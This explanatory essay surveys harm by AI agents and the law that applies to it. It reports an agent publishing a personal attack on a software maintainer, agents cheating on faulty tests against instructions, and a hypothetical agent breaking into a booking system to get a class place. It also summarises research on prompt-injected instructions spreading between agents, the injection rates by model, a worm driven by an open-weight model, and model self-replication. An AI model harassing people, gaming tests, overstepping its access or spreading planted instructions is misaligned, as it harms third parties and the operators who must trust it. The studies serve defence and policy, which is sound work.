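The operator also switched between models from several providers, so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing. They may have wanted privacy. But a provider can only block an agent if it notices a problem, which is harder when it sees only a few hours of the agent's week. The company whose model wrote the attack presumably processed the whole text and evidently didn't stop it.

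### Six more days

Shambaugh wrote on February 12 that no central actor could shut such agents down. That is largely true of OpenClaw agents, but less true of this one, because its account and blog were both on GitHub, which could presumably have removed them. Shambaugh wrote on the closed request that personal attacks like these would normally lead to an immediate ban, but that he would wait to see how the situation developed. He later asked GitHub not to delete the account, to preserve a public record.

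During the six days, the agent kept offering code to other projects and writing on its blog, but it published no further attacks. Kim Bruning, a reader of the blog, reported that many people had posted text on the agent's pages meant to make Claude refuse to continue, and that there were numerous attempts at prompt injection. An agent told to answer comments without asking would have had to read some of these, so leaving it running had become riskier than before the attack.

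Morris and Kamkar soon lost control of their worms, but the operator could stop the agent by turning off one virtual machine. The agent remained active on GitHub until Shambaugh asked for it to stop, after the statement appeared.

In March, Shambaugh told Weiss that the operator was still anonymous. Tracing them would take a subpoena to GitHub for an email address, another to the email provider, and perhaps more after that. He said he didn't consider the article libellous, but it had bothered him that other people might read it and get the wrong idea.

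On November 14, Matias (2026) linked to the case and asked whether anyone was collecting examples of harassment by AI agents, since he expected both deliberate and unintended cases to become more common. Any such collection would probably miss many cases. Shambaugh told Weiss he had been lucky, because this agent said it was an agent, didn't write like a human, and picked a target who already knew what agents could do. Someone without that knowledge might reasonably have concluded that an angry stranger was targeting them.

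## Tests of instructions that spread between agents, 2024 to 2026

The MJ Rathbun agent harmed someone without infecting any other agent. Researchers have also tested whether text can spread between agents as a worm does, by getting each one to send it on. In 2024 Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated Morris II, text that copied itself between AI email assistants. Zhang, Wei and colleagues point out in *AgentWorm* (2026) that Morris II ran on simplified assistants and never gained lasting control of them.

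### Passing text down a chain

Zhang and colleagues tested an unmodified version of OpenClaw from March 2026. They ran several agents on one computer in an isolated network, each with its own files, and let them communicate only through a program that imitated chat channels. The researchers infected one agent, and the agents then had up to three attempts at infecting each target, with no human involved.

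An attempt counted as a success only if the target did three things. It had to save the instructions in its own configuration file, carry out a test task after a restart, and pass the instructions on during an ordinary conversation. All three happened in 63% of 2,250 trials, but the five models differed widely:

| Model | Saved the instructions | Carried out the task | Passed them on | All three |
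|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 96% | 89% | 95% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92% | 85% | 89% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 64% | 61% | 63% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 66% | 62% | 64% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 65% | 48% | 55% | 40% |
| Average | 77% | 69% | 73% | 63% |

Kimi-K2.5 passed the instructions on more often than it carried out the task. An agent like that might do nothing suspicious on its owner's machine and still infect others. A first refusal also gave little protection. DeepSeek-V3.2 complied with the first attempt in 54% of trials and with at least one of the three attempts in 78%.

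Success depended more on how the instructions reached the agent than on the task. Instructions that arrived through a skill succeeded in 82% of trials, compared with 55% for direct messages and 51% for web pages. In an adapted version of the test, instructions also succeeded in 57% of trials on Hermes Agent, a separately developed program, so the weakness isn't limited to OpenClaw.

The researchers also followed 90 chains of infection for up to five hops. With direct messages, each agent rewrote the text for the next one, so the instructions became vaguer and sounded less like orders. About 74% of these hops succeeded. Skills and web pages delivered the same file every time, and 96% of hops by skill and 86% by web page succeeded. At those rates, about 30% of chains would survive four hops by direct message, compared with 85% by skill.

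An outbreak can grow even if many chains of infection break, because each agent may pass the text to several others. At a 74% chance of infection per contact, an agent that reached only two others would infect about 1.5 of them on average. Zhang and colleagues project that about 95% of 40,000 agents would end up infected even if all of them used the most resistant model. But they assumed, rather than measured, that every agent meets five others in each round and that owners clean up only 5% of infections per round.

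In *Mind Viruses* (2026), Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues studied ideas that spread by persuasion. They call an idea or goal a mind virus if an agent that adopts it tries to pass it on. In one experiment, six agents shared a coding project and one of them tried to convert the rest. In another, agents met in pairs and kept only their saved files between meetings, including a "soul" document like MJ Rathbun's. The researchers had selected the texts for how well they spread, so an ordinary post would presumably spread less.

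In one run, a group of agents using Claude Haiku 4.5 took up the cause of whales. They wrote code for translating whale calls and planned to contact whale researchers, but couldn't because they had no email. Harmful ideas generally spread less well. In the coding experiment, the belief that AI should dominate humans spread among agents using Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not among those using Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4.

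The pairs also received texts with instructions that ranged from writing a cryptocurrency advertisement to deleting a user's files. For each of four such actions, the researchers found a text that spread with both Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.4 was roughly as susceptible as Haiku, although it is a more capable model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. Even the agent that started with the text refused to follow it, deleted it and warned the other agent.

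Ideas changed as they spread, much as they did in the direct messages between OpenClaw agents. After several hops, a text about American dominance had become a concern for the type of computer system the agents ran on. But in these chains, a diluted text could still spread as well as before. An author who released one might lose control of both its content and its spread.

### Cheating without an attacker

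In both of those studies, the researchers deliberately gave one agent something to spread. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) examined a habit that agents picked up from seeing each other's work. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. They could accept the failure, report the test, or cheat, against instructions, by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected.

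Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and fixed the plan for each experiment in advance. Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Agents seem to treat the "accepted" label partly as permission, but even a rejected cheat shows them how to pass the test.

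For a larger test, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Every agent could see the code of six neighbours, with no labels. The share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

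No attacker told the agents to copy a cheat, but Vaid planted the first one in most experiments. Agents also cheated without a planted example. In teams that started with no earlier work to look at, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, mainly because their instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

About 80% of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the models' ranking may depend on the setting. All the tasks were programming problems, and hobbyists' agents seldom share a graded record of their code. An upvote on Moltbook might work a little like an acceptance, but these experiments didn't test that.

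### Warnings and sandboxes

Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a short warning almost completely stopped the spread between pairs of agents. The warning, a paragraph added to the soul document, described mind viruses as patterns of thought that try to spread themselves. It still worked when the researchers selected new texts to get past it. In many cases, the warned agent persuaded the infected one to remove the text.

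Most of the study's experiments used Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the result is safest to read as applying to those two models. It doesn't show that the same paragraph would protect an agent running on Minimax-M2.5 or Kimi-K2.5.

Warnings were much less effective in the OpenClaw tests. Zhang and colleagues tried three sets of written rules that OpenClaw users had published. Without them, 65% of attempts on four models succeeded. General advice to be careful cut that to 55%, and a rule against treating outside text as instructions cut it to 53%. The strictest rules, which also told agents not to change their own configuration when strangers asked, still left it at 37%. Neither study tested the other's warning, and the difference between their results might come from the models, the wording or the repeated attempts. Agents may also have applied the rules mainly to messages and still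 followed instructions in skills.

In Vaid's experiments, warnings worked much better if they came before a cheat was marked as accepted. With one cheater in a team's record, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That number fell to 12 after one honest agent posted a warning, and to 2 after two warnings. In another experiment, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning when the record already labelled the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%.

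Technical limits were more reliable than written ones, though not all of them stopped the spread. When Zhang and colleagues took the more obvious step of restricting the commands an agent could run, the test task never ran, but 75% of agents still saved the instructions and 70% still passed them on. OpenClaw's own sandbox stopped the spread in every trial because, when a session ended, it discarded any changes the agent had made to its configuration. MJ Rathbun's operator had put the whole agent inside a virtual machine, presumably including its configuration, which would not have discarded such changes.

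In April, Zhang and colleagues searched GitHub for public OpenClaw configurations. They found 14 active deployments and 36 backups of users' settings, and none of the 50 had the sandbox or the limits on commands switched on. Of the backups, 29 required a login, which controls who can give the agent orders but not what it reads.

The sample of 14 active deployments is small, but the true share of operators who use the sandbox is probably low. If one in five used it, a random sample of 14 would include none of them only about 4% of the time. However, people who publish their settings may not be typical, and the researchers checked before OpenClaw's August release. Convenience is one likely reason for the gap. One operator complained that approving commands took 20 to 30 minutes a day and went back to an older version.

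### A worm that brought its own model

The OpenClaw tests needed targets that were already running an agent. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a program closer to the Morris worm. It broke into ordinary computers, using an open-weight model to work out how to enter each one. It ran the model on captured machines that were powerful enough, so no company could stop it by refusing its requests.

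The group, based mainly at the University of Toronto, tested the worm on 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and small internet-connected devices. The researchers had deliberately given the machines common weaknesses. In 15 seven-day runs without human direction, the worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, or about 62%, and gained high-level access to an average of 23.1. The researchers report this second figure as 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. They probably divided 23.1 by 31.3, the average number of weaknesses the worm identified.

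The Toronto worm spread from one machine to about 21 in a week, doubling roughly every day and a half, while the Samy worm doubled every hour. The Toronto worm's main advantage was flexibility. It read published advisories to exploit three weaknesses that became public only after its model's training had ended, and when one approach failed, it could try another.

The test shows that a model small enough to run on a single graphics processor can keep a worm going for a week without help. The 62% figure isn't an estimate of what would happen in an ordinary office, because the researchers chose weaknesses for the worm to find.

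### How the Toronto group tested it without releasing it

Guan and colleagues kept every run inside a virtual network. The software that managed the simulated machines also controlled what they could connect to, and the researchers verified the setup at launch. They built features into the worm to contain its spread and gave it no tools for hiding. They left out improvements that would have helped conceal the worm and weren't needed to show that the threat was real.

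The research team also had to consider that someone could steal the worm even if it never escaped. They told university officials how sensitive the experiments were so that the university could help defend the equipment. Only the team has access to the code, under the university's oversight. The university is working on a process that would let outside researchers apply to use the code after vetting.

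Before publishing, the group asked several university offices for advice and told several Canadian government bodies about the threat. Those conversations influenced the containment, the review before publication and the choice of what to publish. The public paper leaves out how the researchers organised the model's reasoning, which tools it had, and details such as machine names. The group plans to release the test network and describe its containment methods so that others can study defences safely.

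Neither Morris nor Towns could track how far his program spread. The Toronto group kept its worm contained and has counts from 15 complete runs, which are much better evidence than a release would have produced. This is a strong argument against the claim that people will believe in a danger only after someone has released it.

Their approach still had drawbacks. Outsiders can't fully check the results without the missing details, and the account of the precautions comes from the people who took them. Criminals can also learn from even a censored paper that such a worm can work. Other groups were more open. Zhang and colleagues released a minimal version of their program, and Papadopoulos and colleagues released their code. The person behind the 2012 internet census and the White Team had disagreed in much the same way about whether to publish.

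### Anthropic's warning about household devices

In October 2026, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman warned that a similar worm might soon be able to run without powerful computers. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, they estimate that small open-weight models may be months away from copying themselves between devices such as smart ovens and cheap TV boxes. They expect such a worm to spread slowly, taking days to double in number, but to be hard to shut down because it would have no central point to switch off.

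Researchers tested several parts of the process separately. In one test, they split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 TV boxes that cost about $55 each (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). It ran at 0.39 tokens a second, or roughly 17 words a minute (Saxton 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*). In another test, a 9-billion-parameter model got a language model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware.

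The researchers tested how a worm would spread by putting it on one device in a simulated network of eight Android devices. Using GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model, the worm reached all eight in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman projected from past progress that small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, and thought worms built on them might be possible soon after.

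Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of Rocky Linux, objected that the experiment was "engineered to succeed". According to Nolan, Kurtzer pointed out that the researchers' own software had started the programs, that the programs had instructions to spread, and that the target devices required no password. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also mentions that the tests left out some security steps.

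Kurtzer's points about starting the programs and ordering them to spread are relevant to fears that a model will escape by itself, but much less to fears that a person will release one, because every worm in the earlier cases had an author who started it and designed it to spread. The missing passwords are a more serious problem, which the researchers accept. Saxton reports that they call the results an upper bound and say they don't yet have a complete self-replicating program.

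The 2012 census found large numbers of unprotected devices, which supports the view in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) that the threat is less novel than it seems. But most of those devices couldn't run even the census's small program, let alone a language model. Saxton tried a much smaller model on the cheap computer that runs part of his home and gave it a list of three devices it could control. It followed his rules at first, then tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list and didn't exist. One home test proves little, but it fits Anthropic's finding that small models still make mistakes over several steps.

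### From test networks to real ones

Researchers can measure how often a contact between agents passes on instructions under chosen conditions, but they usually set the number of contacts themselves. In the mind virus experiments, for instance, the software connected two agents and delivered their messages. Outside the laboratory, agents may meet rarely or be busy with something else.

Papadopoulos and colleagues built a private copy of Moltbook, but they couldn't find a text that spread well through its posts alone. The agents were more suspicious of posts than of direct messages, and unrelated posts diluted the text's effect. The researchers got moderate spread only when they combined the text with a conventional malicious program, and only with Gemini 3 Flash.

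These networks also contain no people. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that human messages would distract real agents, and that someone might notice an odd request and step in. They expect real outbreaks to spread more slowly than the ones in their tests. But laboratory tests can also understate the danger. The mind virus agents had few tools and little time, while a determined attacker could keep changing the text for months.

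Estimates of the damage AI-enabled worms could cause are mostly expert judgment. The *Report Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, surveyed experts on the chance of an attack costing at least $10 billion in 2026. Their median estimate roughly tripled if the ability to build such worms became widely available. According to the report, the sample was small and the underlying evidence fragmentary.

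None of these studies reports a confirmed case of instructions spreading by themselves among hobbyists' agents. The most direct evidence comes from Papadopoulos and colleagues, who examined real activity on Moltbook and found several attempts but no sign that any had been very successful. A text could still have reached a few agents and died out, and posts on one public site reveal little about email or private chats. To confirm a case, someone would need to find the same text in the saved files of agents with different owners, along with the messages that carried it from one to the next, and few owners are likely to check those files.

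## Legal responsibility for harm that was not intended

When a hobbyist's agent hurts someone, the operator can often say truthfully that they never wanted it to. Morris's lawyers said much the same about his worm, and a jury convicted him anyway. On appeal, the judges had to decide how much of the outcome he needed to have intended for the conviction to stand.

### United States v. Morris

Prosecutors charged Morris under a computer crime law that Congress had passed in 1986, two years before the worm. It applied to anyone who intentionally accessed a "federal interest computer" without authorization and thereby damaged information or prevented its authorized use, causing losses of at least $1,000 within a year. Federal interest computers included the government's own.

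Morris had meant to enter other people's machines, but he argued that the government also had to prove that he meant to stop people from using them. Suppose a town punishes anyone who "intentionally enters a neighbour's garden, and thereby breaks a window". A boy climbs the fence to fetch a ball and accidentally breaks a greenhouse window. Whether he is guilty depends on whether "intentionally" applies only to entering the garden or also to breaking the window.

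In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided that the word "intentionally" in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applied only to the unauthorized access, not to the damage. Prosecutors had pointed to a comma between the two, but the judges didn't think a comma could settle the matter, so they compared the wording with an earlier version. In 1984 Congress had required that a person "knowingly" got into a computer and "knowingly" did something harmful there. In 1986 it changed the word to "intentionally" and used it only once, next to the access. A Senate committee had wanted the stricter word to protect people who got into someone else's files by accident, a concern that also related to access.

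Morris had some good evidence. The same Senate committee had described the new offence as aimed at people who "intentionally alter, damage, or destroy" data, and a House committee had called it a "malicious damage" felony. He also argued that other parts of the law still mentioned the person's state of mind twice because they used a different standard each time, so Congress had to state both. The judges found this plausible, but it didn't explain why the 1984 version had repeated the same word.

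Morris also argued that he had only exceeded the access he already had, since he was allowed to use computers at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley. The judges replied that he had exploited flaws in two network programs to do things the programs were never meant to do, and that the worm guessed passwords on machines where he had no account. They compared him to someone with permission to use the State Department's computers who damages the Defense Department's.

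The judges accepted much of what Morris's defenders said about him. They wrote that he wanted to demonstrate weak security, and that he designed the worm to use little computing time and to die whenever someone shut a machine down. Their description isn't strong evidence of his motive, because the appeal didn't depend on it. But he had deliberately broken into the computers, so it was no defence that he hadn't intended the damage.

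Robert Morris received three years' probation and 400 hours of community service, and had to pay a fine of $10,050 and the costs of his supervision. The worm cost the worst-affected site more than $53,000, which was more than five times the fine.

### How US law grades intent now

Congress has since rewritten the offence. The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030*, makes the maximum penalty depend partly on the person's state of mind about the damage:

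| What the person did | State of mind about the damage | Highest usual prison term, first offence |
|---|---|---|
| Knowingly sent a program or command | Intended it | 10 years |
| Intentionally accessed a computer without authorization | Reckless about it | 5 years |
| Intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, causing both damage and financial loss | None required | 1 year |

The 10-year and 5-year maximum prison sentences apply only if the offence caused one of several listed harms, such as losses of at least $5,000 in a year, damage to ten or more computers, or a physical injury. Otherwise the maximum is one year. The law now protects practically any computer connected to the internet.

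Morris lost his argument, but it would have made a difference under this version of the law. If the same events happened today, a prosecutor who couldn't prove that he intended the damage would probably charge him with causing it recklessly, which is close to what Cornell's commission concluded. He would then face up to 5 years in prison instead of 10.

A person can intend damage without malice, however, because American law defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. Towns meant to replace people's wallpaper, and Welchia's author meant to delete files and change how Windows worked. A prosecutor could argue that both intended damage, although Towns was joking and Welchia's author was probably trying to help. The defence could answer that a patched computer is in better condition than before. But if the prosecutor won, a prank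 could fall into a more serious category of offence than the Morris worm, which did far more harm.

### What counts as authorized access

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant, took money to look up a license plate in a database that he had permission to use only for police work. In June 2021 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he had not violated the computer crime law. The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) explains that someone with valid access to a computer breaks this law only by going into files, folders or databases that are completely off limits, not by opening permitted ones for a bad reason. The three dissenting justices compared Van Buren to a person who has permission to enter land for one purpose and uses it for another, which they considered trespass.

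The majority described access as a gate that is either up or down, and Lawfare suggests they may have meant something like a password check. The majority left open whether a written rule can also bar access. In the Congressional Research Service's example, an employee does not break the law by playing solitaire on a computer meant only for work, but might by opening a games folder that company policy puts completely off limits, even if the folder has no password.

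The ruling would hardly have helped Morris, because his worm guessed passwords. It could matter a great deal to people who run agents, because many websites' terms of use forbid automated visitors. An agent that books a table on such a site may break those terms without bypassing any technical barrier.

Under *9-48.000*, its charging policy from May 2022, the Justice Department will not prosecute people just for violating the terms of a website that is open to the public. But if the site's owner sends someone a clear written demand to stay away, the department treats any further visits as unauthorized. An operator who receives such a letter and leaves the agent running is therefore in a much worse legal position than before.

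### Good-faith research in the United States and Britain

Under the same policy, prosecutors should decline a case if the evidence shows that the person intended, and carried out, good-faith security research. Such research means accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to make such systems or their users safer. *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* describes this as the first such instruction.

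Few of the people who released worms would have qualified. The person who ran the 2012 internet census took considerable care and published the results, but did it mainly for fun, so security wasn't the sole purpose. The White Team would have a better claim because the definition includes correcting flaws, but their program stayed on strangers' routers and could receive new instructions, which went well beyond correcting a weak password.

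The policy also gives only limited protection to people who do qualify. It guides prosecutors but gives defendants no right they can enforce in court. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* points out that the policy has no effect on civil claims, so a company can still sue a researcher whom the government would not prosecute.

Britain's main law is the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, passed to secure computers against unauthorised access or modification. One criticism, made in written evidence to the UK Parliament, is that it bans all unauthorised access, even by people trying to defend a system. In 2020 the Criminal Law Reform Network recommended making harm a requirement, according to Computer Weekly. If entering a computer without permission is already a crime, a worm author like Morris gains little by arguing that he never meant to do damage.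 American law can also punish someone who breaks in and obtains information without damaging anything, but its offences for damage depend on what happened afterwards.

In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised a legal defence for researchers who met certain safeguards. The government announced in May 2026 that it would amend the Act. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, based on sources briefed by officials, describes a narrow proposal that would cover only scanning internet-connected systems. Researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a weakness. They could not check whether the weakness was real, although system owners often ask for proof before they act.

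The defence would also be open only to British nationals with a particular professional accreditation. About 300 people had it, or 0.4% of the nearly 70,000 who work in the field. Officials said they were still refining the plan, so the version that reaches Parliament may be broader.

This proposal would require researchers to carry out the tests personally. According to The Record, the government had not addressed whether work done by an AI agent would count. A hobbyist who told an agent to look for weak passwords on other people's devices would probably have no protection anyway, because few hobbyists have the required accreditation.

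### When the agent chose the harmful act

Morris's program broke into computers because he wrote it to do so, but the operator of an agent may have asked for something ordinary and learned only afterwards how the agent did it. Whether the operator is responsible depends on the kind of case.

Negligence is the easiest legal claim to apply to agents, because the injured person doesn't have to show that anyone intended the harm. The California Senate Judiciary Committee summarizes the state's general rule as making people responsible for injuries they cause by failing to take ordinary care in managing their property or themselves. The injured person would usually have to show that the operator was careless towards them, and that the carelessness caused harm a reasonable person could have foreseen.

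It is less clear what ordinary care means for someone who runs an agent at home. A claimant could point to warnings in the software's documentation, a sandbox the operator left off, or a task the operator never checked on. Precautions also have to match the danger, so MJ Rathbun's sandbox, which protected only the operator, would be a weak defense against a claim from someone the agent wrote about.

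Defamation would be the more natural claim for someone in Scott Shambaugh's position, although he said he didn't consider the article libellous. In the United States, the person suing generally has to show that the publisher made a false statement of fact about them to other people, that it hurt their reputation, and that the publisher was at least negligent about whether it was true. A public figure has to show that the publisher knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about it. Calling someone insecure is probably an opinion, but invented details about their life can be false statements of fact.

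An operator who never read an article can hardly have known that it contained falsehoods. They may still have been negligent in letting an agent publish articles about named people without review. MJ Rathbun's operator learned that people were reacting badly to the article but left it online. This makes their failure to read it harder to defend, though it doesn't prove that they knew it was false.

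Criminal charges for breaking into a computer would be much harder to prove against such an operator. Justice Department policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorized. The ruling against Morris also helps the operator, because it required prosecutors to prove that he intended the access, though not the damage, and an operator may have intended neither.

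### California's AB 316

Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's bill AB 316 addresses one argument that people might make in civil cases. It passed its final Assembly vote 78 to 0 and became law on October 13, 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025). The law firm Baker Botts notes that it took effect on January 1, 2026, a few weeks before Moltbook opened. Krell was probably thinking more about companies than hobbyists, since her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) mentions cases in which AI had encouraged children to harm themselves.

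FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* reproduces a provision that applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the person suing. Such a defendant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The provision covers operators who never wrote or changed the AI's code, because they still used it.

AB 316 doesn't make operators automatically liable. A claimant still has to prove the case, and operators can dispute that their agent caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or show that someone else was partly to blame.

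An operator can't avoid responsibility by arguing that the agent acted by itself, but they can argue that a reasonable person wouldn't have expected what it did. These arguments may be difficult to separate, because the best evidence that the act was unexpected may be that the agent had no instructions to do it. Judges will have to decide how much of that evidence to allow. The second argument should become weaker as more people hear about agents that behave unexpectedly, because later incidents will be easier to foresee.

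The law applies only to civil cases. In a criminal case, an operator can still say that the agent chose to break in, because that is directly relevant to what the operator intended.

### "Get me a place"

Suppose a woman wants to join a pottery class that is full. She tells her agent "get me a place" and goes to work. The agent guesses the password to the studio's staff page, deletes another customer's booking and gives her the place. The studio pays a technician $1,800 to find out what happened. (In the gym case reported in August, an agent also removed someone from a waiting list.)

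A prosecutor might charge her with reckless damage. Under a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, the government must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that she intentionally accessed the computer without authorization and that by doing so she recklessly impaired its data or operation. It must also prove that the law protects this computer, which is easy because the studio takes bookings online. The deleted booking is clear evidence of impaired data.

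The access is the weak part of the case, because recklessness is enough for the damage but not for the access. Proving that she ignored a risk that the agent might guess passwords would therefore not be enough. The prosecutor could argue that she used the agent as Morris used his worm, so its break-in was hers. But Morris designed his program to break in, whereas she may have expected hers to join a waiting list or phone the studio.

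The prosecutor would need evidence that she wanted or expected the agent to get past the password. An earlier message telling it to use any means necessary would help, and so would a record that it had done the same at another studio and that she had approved. An operator who suspected break-ins and deliberately avoided checking would be at greater risk than one who was merely careless, because American courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

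If the prosecutor proved reckless damage, the maximum penalty would probably be a year in prison, because the studio's costs are well below $5,000, the agent affected only one computer, and nobody got hurt.

The case would be different if the agent had reached the other booking through the woman's own customer account, without guessing a password, because she had permission to use the studio's computer for some things. The Justice Department says it will bring charges for access "without authorization" only if the person had no permission to use the computer under any circumstances. That would seem to rule out the reckless damage charge. The department might still accuse her of exceeding her access, since its policy gives entering someone else's account as an example. But the prosecutor would again have to prove that she knew what made the access unauthorized.

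The studio could also sue under the same federal law, which gives anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation two years to do so. It would still have to prove the violation, including the intentional access, and show either losses of at least $5,000, which its $1,800 does not reach, or one of a few more serious harms. It could not use this law to sue the agent's developers for careless design, because Congress ruled out claims for negligently designed software.

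The studio's best option would be a negligence claim under California law, which would require it to show only that its version was more likely than not. The studio could argue that she gave a vague order to an agent with broad access, let it act without approval, and didn't check what it did. AB 316 would prevent her from arguing in defense that the agent broke in by itself. She could still argue that nobody would expect a booking request to end in a break-in, or that the studio was partly at fault for using an easily guessed password.

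The customer who lost her place in the pottery class would have a harder time winning damages. She could show that the agent caused her loss, but courts are often reluctant to award damages for a purely financial loss caused by carelessness. The place also isn't worth much, so she will probably get an apology and perhaps a refund.

If the studio writes to the operator about the break-in and the agent does it again the following week, both cases become much stronger. The operator can no longer say that she didn't know what the agent might do, and a court would expect her to have restricted it or turned it off.

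### Should people face punishment for harmless intent?

The main argument for punishing people like Morris is that the harm doesn't depend on what they wanted. His victims lost as many days of work as they would have lost to a saboteur. Also, almost anyone can claim afterwards to have meant well, and Spafford worried that accepting this excuse would encourage more releases. The Justice Department tells its prosecutors to consider whether a case would deter others, especially if it involves a new kind of crime or technique. The first prosecutions of people who run agents could easily fit that description.

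Deterrence requires people to think about the law before they act, and there is little sign that the worms' creators did. Towns admitted that he hadn't really considered it. Morris may have, since he launched his worm from another university, but he seems to have responded to the risk by hiding rather than stopping. The people behind Welchia, the census and Wifatch stayed anonymous, and a severe penalty has little effect on someone who doesn't expect to be identified. Outcomes have also been uneven, with Kamkar getting probation for his prank and Towns getting a job.

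The main argument against punishment is that it also frightens people who do useful work. The evidence submitted to the UK Parliament cites a 2023 survey in which 71% of researchers who study threats worried about accidentally breaking the Computer Misuse Act. That evidence comes from people campaigning to change the law, and researchers who worry about the law may still carry on with their work. But The Record reports that some British firms already run sensitive work through countries with clearer rules. Jen Ellis, an independent adviser to the government, told The Record that tying legal protection to professional certificates would "criminalise the individual, not the act".

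British officials fear that a broad defence would give criminals an excuse. That risk is real if a defendant only has to claim good intentions, but smaller if they also have to show how they tried to avoid harm and what they did with their findings, as under the American policy.

These concerns are a good reason to protect a researcher who finds an open database and reports it, as Wiz did with Moltbook's, but a much weaker reason to protect someone who releases a program that spreads through strangers' machines. Worm researchers would lose little useful knowledge if they were required to use their own machines, as the Toronto group did, or machines whose owners had agreed.

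It is harder to say what would deter hobbyists who run agents, because many don't expect their agents to do anything wrong. The threat of prison for break-ins does little to deter someone who only wanted an agent to get them a place in a class. The prospect of paying for the damage might persuade more hobbyists to limit what their agents can do unattended, but only if victims can find the operators.
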